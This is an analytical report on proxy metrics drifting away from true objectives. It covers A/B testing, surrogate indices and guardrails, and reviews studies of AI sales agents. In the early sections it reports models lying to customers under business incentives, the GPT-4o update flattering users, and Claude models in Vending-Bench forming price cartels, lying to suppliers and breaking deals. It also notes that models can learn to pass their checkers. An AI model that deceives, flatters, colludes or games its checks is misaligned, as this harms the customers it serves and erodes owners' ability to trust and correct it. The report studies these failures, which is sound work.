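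Some of the trial's revenue figures are hard to reconcile. Javo brought in 10.0% more per visitor than no chatbot and 16.9% more than GPT-5.2. If both figures are right, the GPT-5.2 chatbot reduced revenue by about 6%, which would be surprising given how well the chatbot in Fang and colleagues' trial did. The two chatbots also looked identical until a visitor sent a message, and only 8% of visitors did. Conversions among those visitors were 21.6% higher with Javo. Unless their orders also became larger, they would have had to account for about 78% of revenue to produce a 16.9% difference overall. The audit of replies does not depend on these figures, though the same company ran it.

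### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

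Adding a useful signal such as user ratings can make the reward favour flattery over honesty, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply scores higher whenever user ratings make up more than one third of the total.

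OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because its measures included thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will also do well in a test that counts their approval. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

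In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also said a single default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

The update shows that a model can please users in a test and still behave in ways its developer considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about the effect of user ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account does not compare results with and without the ratings. Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users isolates this effect better.

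### When the goal is only in the instructions

A model can also mislead people without being trained for sales if its instructions give it a reason to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test of models acting as customer service agents. Each model first answers a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund to their card. If it answers correctly, it is given a private business objective that favours the wrong outcome, such as keeping the refund as store credit, and talks to a simulated customer. Its instructions don't tell it to lie. If it then denies that the customer is entitled to a card refund, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

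The researchers tested 18 models, which lied in about 25% of cases on average under the business objective. GPT-5.5 never lied, Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in about 53% of cases. The average rose to 69% when the instructions explicitly told the models to deceive. With no conflicting objective, the rate was at most 2.1% for the 16 models with reported figures.

The customer's initial trust hardly changed how often models lied, but it strongly affected whether the lies worked. Among the 11 models that lied most, 18% of lies succeeded with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. The researchers designed the trusting customers to check fewer claims, so we can't infer from the size of this gap how real people would respond. The choice of audience still matters for training, because a model that learns from successful conversations will receive more reward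 for lying if its customers rarely check.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models El and Zou used, to reach the outcome the company preferred. The model lied in 51% of cases before training and 52% afterwards, a change well within the margin of error. Training it to give customers what they were owed reduced the rate to 40%. The lack of an increase is not strong evidence against El and Zou's result, because only 10% of the practice conversations ended as the company preferred, so the model had few successes to learn from.

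The product can influence how honest a seller is. Honest answers help sell a good product but can lose the sale of a defective one. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) gave six models a product's true features and known defects, then had a buyer ask five factual questions. They varied the product's quality, the reward for selling it, and the instructions, which ranged from banning manipulation to permitting it. Product quality had 3.3 times as much effect on false or misleading answers as the instructions, and the reward had the least effect.

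All six models complied with an explicit ban in the sales task. However, a model's behaviour in one task was a poor guide to its behaviour in others. For example, the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. Across five tasks, including bargaining and debating, the average correlation between the models' rankings was only 0.055.

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, gives models a broader goal. Each model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Radio Royal quotes the instruction given to Claude Opus 4.6 as "Do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and dropped the other tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports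 that some of those tactics returned with Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price.

In a simulation with results from August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that it also broke 11 agreements, lied to suppliers about better offers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

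Dishonesty may have helped Opus 5 earn more, and Opus 4.8 earned less after dropping most of the deceptive tactics. But the models differ in other ways that affect profit. For example, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting had to condense its memory more than twice as often as Opus 4.7, which may have hurt its performance. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models recognised they were in a simulation, so they might treat real customers and suppliers differently.

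### What could reconcile these findings

The laboratory and field results for sales are compatible, partly because El and Zou found only a small effect. Suppose training makes another 0.32% of pitches misleading, as it did with Llama, and every customer who buys after one of those pitches returns the product. The return rate would then rise by at most about 0.3 percentage points. That is within the 0.5-point increase allowed in Tannenbaum's trial, and Fang and colleagues had too few buyers to detect it. Stable return rates therefore do not show that an agent has stayed honest. Tannenbaum's audit is better evidence because it tested directly for false claims.

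False claims also cost the seller more in a real shop. El and Zou's simulated customers never received a product, so an invented feature could win a sale but could not cause a return. In the invented shop, which earns $40 on each kept sale and loses $20 on each return, the average purchase is worth

$40 − $60r,

where r is the share of purchases that customers return. At a return rate of 4%, a purchase is worth $37.60. If a false claim raises returns to 30%, a purchase is worth $22, so the claim must increase purchases by 71% to pay for itself. If few customers discover the truth and returns rise only to 10%, an 11% increase in purchases is enough. Counting revenue after refunds therefore discourages false claims that customers notice in time, but has little effect on the rest.

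Tannenbaum counted refunds when measuring Javo's success, but the training rewarded replies that came before signs of progress towards a sale. The 34,000 examples of limits are therefore more likely than the refund measure to explain Javo's low rate of unsupported claims.

Instructions to be honest may also have less effect when training rewards something else. Zaman and colleagues' sellers, which had no extra training for sales, obeyed a ban on manipulation. El and Zou's models were told to stay faithful to the source, but rejection fine-tuning reinforced whichever message won, even if it included an invented detail.

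Another possible explanation is that sellers differ in how much they can gain honestly. The retailer in Fang and colleagues' study could sell more by answering questions it had previously ignored and describing products that had no description. A model that already describes a product well has fewer honest ways to improve its pitch, and a model selling a defective product has fewer still. Misleading claims may therefore become more common once the easy improvements have been made, even if early trials find no harm.

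A field trial could test these explanations by comparing Javo with the version trained without limits, using the same filter for both. The trial would audit the conversations as well as count returns. If both versions made equally few false claims, the limits in training would matter less than the filter, the shops' products or the customers' ability to check.

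## How can one tell that a proxy no longer tracks the objective?

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave people very poor search results. According to Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, the number of distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People who couldn't find an answer searched again, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked relevant beside such bad results.

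Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so by their measures the bug was a success. To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries per month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions ÷ users) × (queries ÷ sessions).

Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of Bing's measure of success. A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Satisfied people come back more often, so sessions per user is easier to interpret than queries per session, which can rise because people are struggling or fall because they have given up. The number of users is no help in an A/B test, because the experimenter decides how many people see each version.

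Suppose people normally make 10 visits a month with 2 queries each. A bug that raised queries to 2.3 per visit and cut visits to 9.6 would increase total queries by about 10%, even though people visited less often. Kohavi and colleagues don't report how the bug affected visits, but *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) cites another Bing experiment that deliberately worsened results. People spent more effort rewording their queries and gradually came back less often.

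The bug is an example of causal divergence because it raised the metric without helping anyone. Splitting a metric into its parts can expose this kind of divergence if someone knows whether each part should rise or fall.

### Past experiments

A firm that has run hundreds of A/B tests can check a proxy against their results. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) considers two properties of a proxy. *Sensitivity* is its ability to detect an effect, measured as the share of past experiments in which the proxy changed significantly. *Directionality* is how well its short-term changes agree with long-term changes in the north star metric, measured for example by their correlation across experiments.

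In more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, which covered 70 metrics, the more sensitive metrics tended to correlate less with the north star, long-term daily active users. The short-term value of daily active users had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity.

Zito and colleagues combined several metrics into a weighted average and checked it on more than 500 later experiments. This proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as short-term daily active users. In the experiments where the long-term north star metric changed significantly, the proxy also changed significantly 72% of the time, compared with 40% for short-term daily active users. But the experiments used to build the proxy lasted 30 days, and "long-term" meant the last seven days, so harm that took more than 30 days to appear would have been missed.

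Zito and colleagues also use a *proxy score*, which combines the two properties in one number. Tripuraneni and colleagues use one too, and illustrate it with synthetic results for 554 A/B tests.

| Proxy in the short term | North star fell | North star did not change significantly | North star rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 20 | 90 | 5 |
| Did not change significantly | 10 | 300 | 8 |
| Rose | 2 | 85 | 34 |

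A detection is a test in which both metrics changed significantly in the same direction, and a mistake is one in which they changed significantly in opposite directions. The score is

(detections − mistakes) / tests in which the north star changed significantly,

which here is (54 − 7) / 79, or 0.59. The proxy's sensitivity is 43%.

The seven mistakes are *wrong-sign errors*, which statisticians also call type III errors. The score weights them equally, but a firm that launches whatever raises the proxy would launch the two harmful changes and reject the five helpful ones. A firm mainly worried about doing harm should therefore count the two kinds separately.

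Tripuraneni and colleagues found in 307 real tests that a highly sensitive metric can score poorly. Of their three basic metrics, the most sensitive changed significantly in 37% of tests and scored 0.22, while the least sensitive changed significantly in 6% and scored 0.61. A weighted combination changed significantly in 18% and scored 0.67.

Significant wrong-sign errors seem to be rare. Zito and colleagues found none in their later experiments and put the rate in other analyses at under 1%. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) found none for three common metrics, including time spent, in past experiments at the Indian video company ShareChat.

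These counts leave out every test in which either metric's change was too small to be significant. Tripuraneni and colleagues give a formula that covers all tests, if effects are normally distributed and average zero. The chance that the proxy's measured effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect is

1/2 + arcsin(quality) / π,

where quality is the correlation defined in the first section. Their best proxy had a quality of 0.30, so it would have the right sign about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Many of the errors would involve effects close to zero, where a wrong decision costs little.

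Past experiments can reveal causal divergence of a kind the firm has already produced, but they poorly predict what happens when it starts optimising the metric in new ways. A participant in the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper gave the example of a firm that notices that people who are active on day 7 of an experiment also tend to be active on day 60. If the firm then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but the old correlation will no longer show that people will stay.

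### Noise that looks like agreement

The two groups in an A/B test are never identical. If chance puts a few more keen customers in one group, that group will tend to click more and stay longer even if the new feature does nothing. The measured effects on clicks and retention then agree because the same imbalance skews both.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show how this distorts the comparison. Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. In experiments with n people each, split equally between two versions, the expected result is

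measured covariance = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance across people.

The last term depends on whether people who click more also tend to stay longer. Larger experiments shrink this term, but running more experiments doesn't remove it.

Correlated noise can greatly distort the measured relationship between a proxy and the objective. Tripuraneni and colleagues give a deliberately exaggerated example in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, the noise has twice their variance, and the noise in the two metrics has a correlation of 0.7. The measured effects then have a correlation of 0.53. With the same noise, a true correlation of −0.2 would appear as +0.4, so a harmful proxy would look useful. Clickbait could produce this pattern, because people who click more also tend to buy more, but a clickbait headline can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

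Sigerson and colleagues describe a simple check for whether shared noise makes two metrics move together. Analysts take past experiments and randomly reassign people to imaginary treatment and control groups, so that no true effect exists. If the metrics still move together across these placebo experiments, shared noise is the cause. A firm can also split each real experiment's customers into two random halves and measure the proxy in one half and the north star metric in the other, so that the two measurements have independent errors.

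Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, used such splits on 262 experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando. Provenzano ranked 69 possible proxies on some of the experiments and used the others to estimate the benefit of launching changes based on the top-ranked proxies. With no correction for shared noise in the ranking, the estimated benefit was 0.249 when different customers' data were used to make the launch decision and to measure its benefit, and 0.562 when the same customers' data were used for both. The usual way of checking a proxy, which uses the same customers, therefore more than doubled its apparent value.

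Provenzano found that subtracting the shared noise before ranking proxies can make the ranking less accurate. In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method put two proxies in the right order 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most thorough correction. A milder correction, which adjusted for noise in the proxy but not for the shared noise, was right 85% of the time.

In a worked example from the paper, two proxies have measured covariances of 2.0 and 1.2 with the north star, of which shared noise contributes 1.0 and 0.4. Subtracting the noise leaves 1.0 and 0.8, so the measured order was correct. But the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 while the uncertainty stays about the same, so the firm would need sixteen times as many experiments to be equally sure of the order.

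This works only if the proxies that share the most noise with the north star also track it best. That tended to be true at Zalando, where the rank correlation was 0.65, but clickbait could reverse the relationship. The evidence also comes from only one company. None of the differences between methods was statistically significant in the real experiments, although the methods ranked in nearly the order that the simulations predicted.

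A firm should therefore remove shared noise when testing whether a proxy tracks the north star, but it may do better to leave the noise in when ranking many proxies with limited data. Data can be limited even when there are many experiments. At Zalando, only about 10% of the variation in measured north star effects was real, and a few experiments dominated the results. For the typical proxy, the 262 experiments provided about as much information as ten.

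### Forecasting the long-term result

A *surrogate index* combines several proxies into a forecast of the long-term outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *The Surrogate Index* for cases such as job training, where the effect on lifetime earnings takes decades to appear. An analyst first uses old records to build a model that predicts people's later outcomes from their early behaviour. The analyst then applies the model to the treatment and control groups in a new experiment, and the difference between their average forecasts is the estimated long-term effect.

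In the 2019 version of the paper, Athey, Chetty and colleagues applied the index to a job training experiment in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full results.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the method's three assumptions. The first is that the new experiment assigns treatment at random, or as good as at random given people's traits. The second, described in the first section, is that once you know a person's traits and proxies, also knowing their treatment doesn't help you predict their outcome. The third is that the proxies predict the outcome in the same way in the old records and the new experiment.

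According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), the second assumption can fail because the treatment affects the outcome through something the proxies don't measure, or because a hidden trait influences both the proxies and the outcome.

Suppose a shop's records show that customers who visit at least three times in their first two weeks spend $60 over the next year, while others spend $20. A new email with a countdown timer raises the share of frequent visitors from 30% to 40%. Multiplying this 10-point rise by the $40 gap in spending, the shop predicts an extra $4 per customer. But keen customers visit more and spend more, so the visits may not cause the whole gap. If becoming a frequent visitor adds only $10 to a person's spending, the gain is $1 per customer. If the email also annoys people, and they spend $3 less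 on average without visiting less, the shop loses $2 per customer overall. This is a case of the *surrogate paradox*, in which the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) uses a surrogate index to decide who should receive price discounts. This relies on the assumption that discounts affect later retention and revenue through outcomes already observed, such as how much content subscribers consume and how much they pay at first. The assumption would fail if the discount taught subscribers to threaten to cancel every year.

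*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared such forecasts with later results in Netflix's tests of 1,098 new versions of its personalisation algorithms. The forecasts used 14 days of data on a metric to predict its average daily value over 63 days. They led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day results about 95% of the time. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the forecasts, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all the changes with such a benefit and none that were significantly harmful.

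The 95% agreement is less impressive than it seems. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have agreed with them 79% of the time. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report that 86.5% of forecasts showed no significant effect, but if only 79% of the results did, agreement could not exceed 92.5%. Some of the agreement was also to be expected, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days and both measurements come from the same people, so they share noise.

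Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to get the same gains as from two-month tests, but it could run up to four times as many, so the result is still useful to the company. However, they used early values of a metric to predict the same metric's later average, so they did not test whether a different metric, such as clicks, predicts retention.

Netflix has also judged proxies by the launches they would have led to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) used 123 past tests to estimate the total change in the north star metric under several launch rules. The results favoured a new proxy, which Netflix then adopted. This method doesn't require knowing how the proxy affects the outcome, but it assumes that future changes will resemble past ones.

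### Waiting for the long-term result

The most dependable check is to wait for long-term results. At the workshop on which Sigerson and colleagues base their paper, 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities concluded that a firm can't validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments.

The experts mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. They named three exceptions: changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from online game players, and some pricing experiments. Facebook, for example, removed several quality rules for a random group of users, most importantly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active overall.

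The delay was shorter at YouTube. When it ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. At both companies, clickbait would have looked better in a two-week test.

The claim that reversals are rare is based partly on the experts' own experience, and Sigerson and colleagues note that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop tests that look bad and save long ones for important changes, so they know less about the long-term effects of harmful changes. Reversals also matter more for a system that writes its own adverts than for one that adjusts a page layout, because the former can easily produce clickbait.

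Zito and colleagues recommend checking a proxy over many launches with a *holdback*, a random group of users who don't receive any of the changes launched because of the proxy. Suppose a firm launches 20 changes in a year and its proxy predicts that each will raise retention by 0.1 percentage points. Other users' retention should then be 2 points higher than the holdback group's. If the gap is only 0.5 points, the proxy has overstated the gains. Some shortfall is normal, because a firm that launches only the changes that tested well will include some that did so by luck. If the gap is negative, the launches lowered retention overall.

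Zito and colleagues' company used holdbacks to catch launches with small negative effects, and it recalculates the proxy's weights every five or six months. A holdback can detect all four kinds of divergence if the north star metric is sound. But the results come late, and a holdback that covers many launches at once doesn't show which one was harmful.

### Asking people what they want

A firm can also ask people whether they wanted what the system gave them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent reading. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent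 tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

People rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.022). They rated the algorithm's political tweets lower than the political tweets in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations (p = 0.005). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's A/B tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a company that looked only at time spent would have missed the problem with political tweets.

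The participants were paid online workers, younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They rated tweets one by one in a survey rather than while scrolling. The political result is still good evidence that engagement and stated preference can diverge, because each person rated tweets from both lists without being told which was which.

What people say they want is also a proxy. When Milli and colleagues ranked the same tweets by what participants said they wanted, the new list had less anger and hostility, mainly because it had fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. An owner who wanted to reduce political division therefore could not assume that this ranking would do it.

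Surveys are best at finding causal divergence that people can notice, such as clicks driven by anger or curiosity. They miss harm that people can't see at the time, such as wrong tax advice, and they can reward flattery, as in OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update. Asking again later, when people have had time to find out whether the advice worked, would partly help, but many won't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest.

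Detecting a small difference also takes many ratings. By the standard sample-size formula, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations takes about 4,400 independent ratings of each list, while 0.18 takes about 480. A survey that is large enough to reveal a serious problem with one topic can therefore be too small to show which list people prefer overall.

### Looking at each segment

An average can hide an opposite effect in one part of the data, as it did with the political tweets, or in one group of people. When the invented shop chose each segment's pitch based on purchases, total purchases rose by 14%, but a breakdown by segment would have shown where the problem was.

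| Segment (500 people each) | Purchases, everyone sees P3 | Purchases, personalised | Net margin, everyone sees P3 | Net margin, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual browsers | 4 | 6 | $130 | $60 |
| Informed buyers | 10 | 10 | $370 | $370 |

Purchases by browsers rose by half, but the margin on them fell by more than half. The shop had to measure the true objective in each segment to find this. A breakdown of purchases alone would have made the change look even better.

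*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes an automatic check for whether a proxy still tracks the objective. A segment counts as "fragile" if the proxy's effect there has the opposite sign to the long-term effect on everyone. In simulated A/B tests made from two public data sets, about 13% of segments were fragile in the advertising data and 68% in the data from a video app.

These figures are weak evidence that proxies fail more often in video than in advertising. The video data covered only about 7,000 people, divided into five segments, and small segments can easily show the wrong sign by chance. Amudala also compares the proxy in one segment with the outcome for everyone, so if a change harms one segment, a proxy that correctly falls there will count as fragile.

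The paper's main success rate is also uninformative, because a rule that launched everything would have done equally well. The best proxies led to the right launch decision in 100% of the advertising tests and 97% of the video tests, but launching was the right decision in all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the 30 video tests. The method also chose the same proxies as plain correlation.

A sounder test would compare the proxy's effect with the long-term effect in the same segment, but the estimates would still be noisy. A segment with 5% of the users has a standard error about 4.5 times as large as the whole sample's. A firm that checks 20 independent segments at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. It can repeat the test on new users in the segments that look bad, or set a stricter threshold and accept that it will miss some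 real harm.

Breaking results down by customer group helps when the gap between the proxy and the objective depends on who the person is, but a firm can only group people by traits it has recorded. A shop that knows its customers' ages but not how much they know about the product could check every age group and still not find the customers for whom the proxy fails.

### Checking what the system says

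The checks above rely on people's behaviour or opinions. If the system writes text, an owner can also check the text itself for false claims before they cause returns or complaints. Human auditors can read a sample, as they did in Tannenbaum's trial of the Javo sales agent, or a language model can check thousands of messages at low cost.

A language model makes mistakes as a checker, so its results need correcting. Let s be the share of bad messages that it flags and f the share of good messages that it flags by mistake. The true share of bad messages is then

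(share flagged − f) / (s − f).

In El and Zou's check for unsafe encouragement, GPT-4o missed four of ten cases, which would make s, the share of bad messages caught, about 0.6. Suppose such a checker flags 3% of all messages. If f, the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged, is 1%, then 3.4% of messages are actually bad. That figure falls to 1.7% if f is 2%, and to zero if f is 3%. A small error in f can therefore change the conclusion when bad messages are rare.

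The ten clean messages in El and Zou's check are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate f precisely. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 1%, people would have to label about 300 clean messages and find no false alarms.

Comparing a model before and after training is easier, because false alarms affect both results. But this works only if the checker is equally good at catching problems in both versions. Suppose training raises the share of false claims from 2% to 3% but also makes them subtler, so that the checker catches 60% of them instead of 90%. The checker would flag 1.8% of claims both times, and the owner would see no change. So people should label samples from the new version as well as the old one.

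The risk is greatest when the checker's verdicts are used in training, because the model can then learn to pass its checks, as it did in Williams and colleagues' booking setting.

A judge kept out of training can help detect when a reward model that learned from clicks or thumbs-up ratings no longer tracks the objective. If the reward model's score keeps rising while the separate judge's score falls, the system has probably begun to exploit errors in the reward model. Meta's developers monitored AdLlama in this way. The check fails if the judge and the reward model share a weakness. Two models trained on thumbs-up ratings may both score flattery highly, so at least one separate judge should use evidence that the reward model lacks, such as the product description or whether the customer later returned.

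Which outputs the owner checks also matters. In Wahi's model of five outputs, proxy A overrates two that together make up 4% of what the system ordinarily writes. An owner who reads ten random outputs has a 66% chance of seeing neither. If the owner instead generates 1,000 outputs and reads the ten with the highest scores, almost all ten will be overrated. Reading the top scorers is therefore a good way to find extremal divergence, and the owner can do it before increasing optimisation pressure.

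Random samples are also poor at finding behaviour aimed at a few users, a kind of behaviour that standard benchmarks missed in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a chatbot encourages harmful plans in every conversation with 2% of its users, and a checker flags all of these conversations but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, it would flag about 40, and about half of those would be mistakes. If the owner knows what sets the targeted users apart and groups the conversations accordingly, the checker would flag 100% of one group and 2% of the other.

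If a chatbot's owner doesn't know which user trait changes its replies, testers can write pairs of conversations that differ in only one trait, such as whether the user seems lonely or asks the chatbot to make every decision, and compare the replies. This method can only detect the effects of traits that the testers think to vary.

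## How are mis-specified proxies corrected, and do the corrections hold?

The mildest correction is to measure a later step in the chain from view to kept purchase. If the invented shop counts kept purchases instead of all purchases, it picks the accurate pitch for casual browsers, which yields 7 kept sales per 1,000 people, compared with 6 for the overstated pitch and 5 for the teaser. But by the sample-size formula for A/B tests, the shop would need about 80,000 browsers per pitch to detect the difference between 7 and 6, compared with about 7,600 to detect the overstated pitch's misleading lead in purchases. The shop would also have to wait until customers could no longer return the product.

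### Users who learn to ignore adverts

Google's search engine is the best-documented case of a company switching from an immediate proxy to a later outcome. Showing more adverts raises revenue immediately, but the additional adverts are weaker, and people who repeatedly see weak adverts learn to ignore all of them. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, call this "ads blindness" and attribute it to the quality of the adverts a person has previously seen or clicked.

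An invented example shows why an ordinary test misses it. Suppose a higher *ad load* (the number of adverts shown) raises revenue by 10% on the first day, and people's willingness to click then drifts down by 15%, with most of the change in the first few months. Relative to the old design, revenue on day t is

1.10 × [1 − 0.15 × (1 − e^(−t/60))].

A two-week test would show an average gain of about 8%. The gain disappears after eight weeks, and in the long run the company loses 6.5%.

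Running the test for longer does not isolate the effect of learned behaviour, because seasons and other changes to the system can move revenue by more than that behaviour does. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe two ways to isolate it. The first is to show both groups identical adverts after the test ends, so that any remaining difference in clicking must come from what people learned during the test. The second gives results while the test is still running. Each day, Google shows the new version to a fresh random group who normally see the old one, and compares them with people who have seen the new version for weeks. Both groups see the same page that day, so only their past experience differs.

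Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to ad load and ranking. In each case, people's willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The team then built a model that predicts this long-term change from ad quality, and Google used it to judge ordinary short tests. In 2011 Google also changed its ad auction to give more weight to people's satisfaction after clicking.

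The mobile results led to the largest change. Both the paper and the team's own summary report that Google cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50%, over two years according to the summary. The benefit to the business is less well documented than the cut. The summary describes it as positive but gives no revenue figure, and the paper's abstract states only that less advertising could be neutral or positive for business in the long term.

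The correction also relied on long-term studies that each took about three months and supplied one data point for the model, so Google was short of data. The model worked for changes in advert quality, but changes to the page's appearance were much harder to predict. Because the studies randomised users, they did not measure how advertisers would react. Few firms could afford such a programme, which is one reason for the surrogate index described in the last section.

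### Blending the proxy with the north star

A firm that can measure its north star metric, but only noisily, does not have to choose between it and the proxy. Chou proposes a weighted average of the two measured effects:

blend = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on north star.

The firm launches a change if the blend is significantly above zero, and it chooses the weight a to give the largest expected gain in the north star. For large enough tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

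(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

Σ describes how the true effects on the two metrics vary together across past experiments, and Γ is the part of Σ that links each metric to the north star. Ω describes the noise between individuals, n is the number of people per version, and z is the significance threshold. The formula works like a regression that predicts the true north star effect, with an extra penalty on noisy metrics. The penalty shrinks as n grows, and in a very large test all the weight goes to the north star. The firm estimates Σ and Ω from past tests, drops any metric with a negative weight, and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.

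The table applies this formula to the settings of Chou's main simulation, where the true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8. A "useless" change has no true effect on the north star, and a "helpful" one improves it by one standard deviation of the true effects.

| Launch rule | Useless change launched, n = 1,000 | Helpful change launched, n = 1,000 | Useless change launched, n = 20,000 | Helpful change launched, n = 20,000 |
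|---|---|---|---|---|
| North star only | 5% | 14% | 5% | 80% |
| Proxy only | 28% | 75% | 45% | 88% |
| Blend | 28% | 75% | 21% | 93% |

In the small tests, the blended rule puts 93% of its weight on the proxy, so it behaves like the proxy-only rule. In the large tests, it puts 11% of its weight on the proxy. The proxy-only rule launches more useless changes as tests grow, because precise measurement makes even irrelevant movements in the proxy statistically significant.

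At Netflix, Chou applied the method to 15 A/B tests with 50 versions, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star. At the median size of about 5 million people per version, the best blend was 52% clicks and 48% plays. It was all clicks below about 2 million people and about 90% plays at 25 million. The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every size in the data. These returns are predictions from a model fitted to the same 15 tests, so they don't yet show that Netflix made better launches.

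The percentages are also easy to misread because they depend on each metric's units. In the simulation, effects on the proxy are ten times as large as effects on the north star, so even a weight of 11% gives the proxy slightly more influence over the result. Chou withheld the scales of the Netflix metrics for confidentiality, so the real influence of clicks is unknown.

A blend also does not protect the north star in any single test. With weights of 52% and 48%, a change that raises clicks by 2 units and lowers plays by 1 scores +0.56, and the firm will launch it if the measurements are precise enough. That may be the right decision on average, given how clicks and plays moved together in past experiments, but once a system discovers clickbait, its changes no longer come from the same distribution as those experiments.

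### Penalties and hard limits

A *guardrail metric* is a measure that must not worsen while another is being optimised. An owner can build one into the system in two ways. If P is the proxy and H is some harm, such as returns, a weighted penalty makes the system

maximise P − λH,

while a hard constraint makes it

maximise P subject to H ≤ c.

Under the penalty with weight λ, the system accepts another unit of harm whenever it raises the proxy by more than λ units. Under the constraint, harm up to c is not penalised, and no gain in the proxy can justify harm beyond c.

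Suppose the invented shop subtracts returns from purchases (λ = 1), and its text generator then finds a fourth pitch, P4, that pressures browsers with a false deadline.

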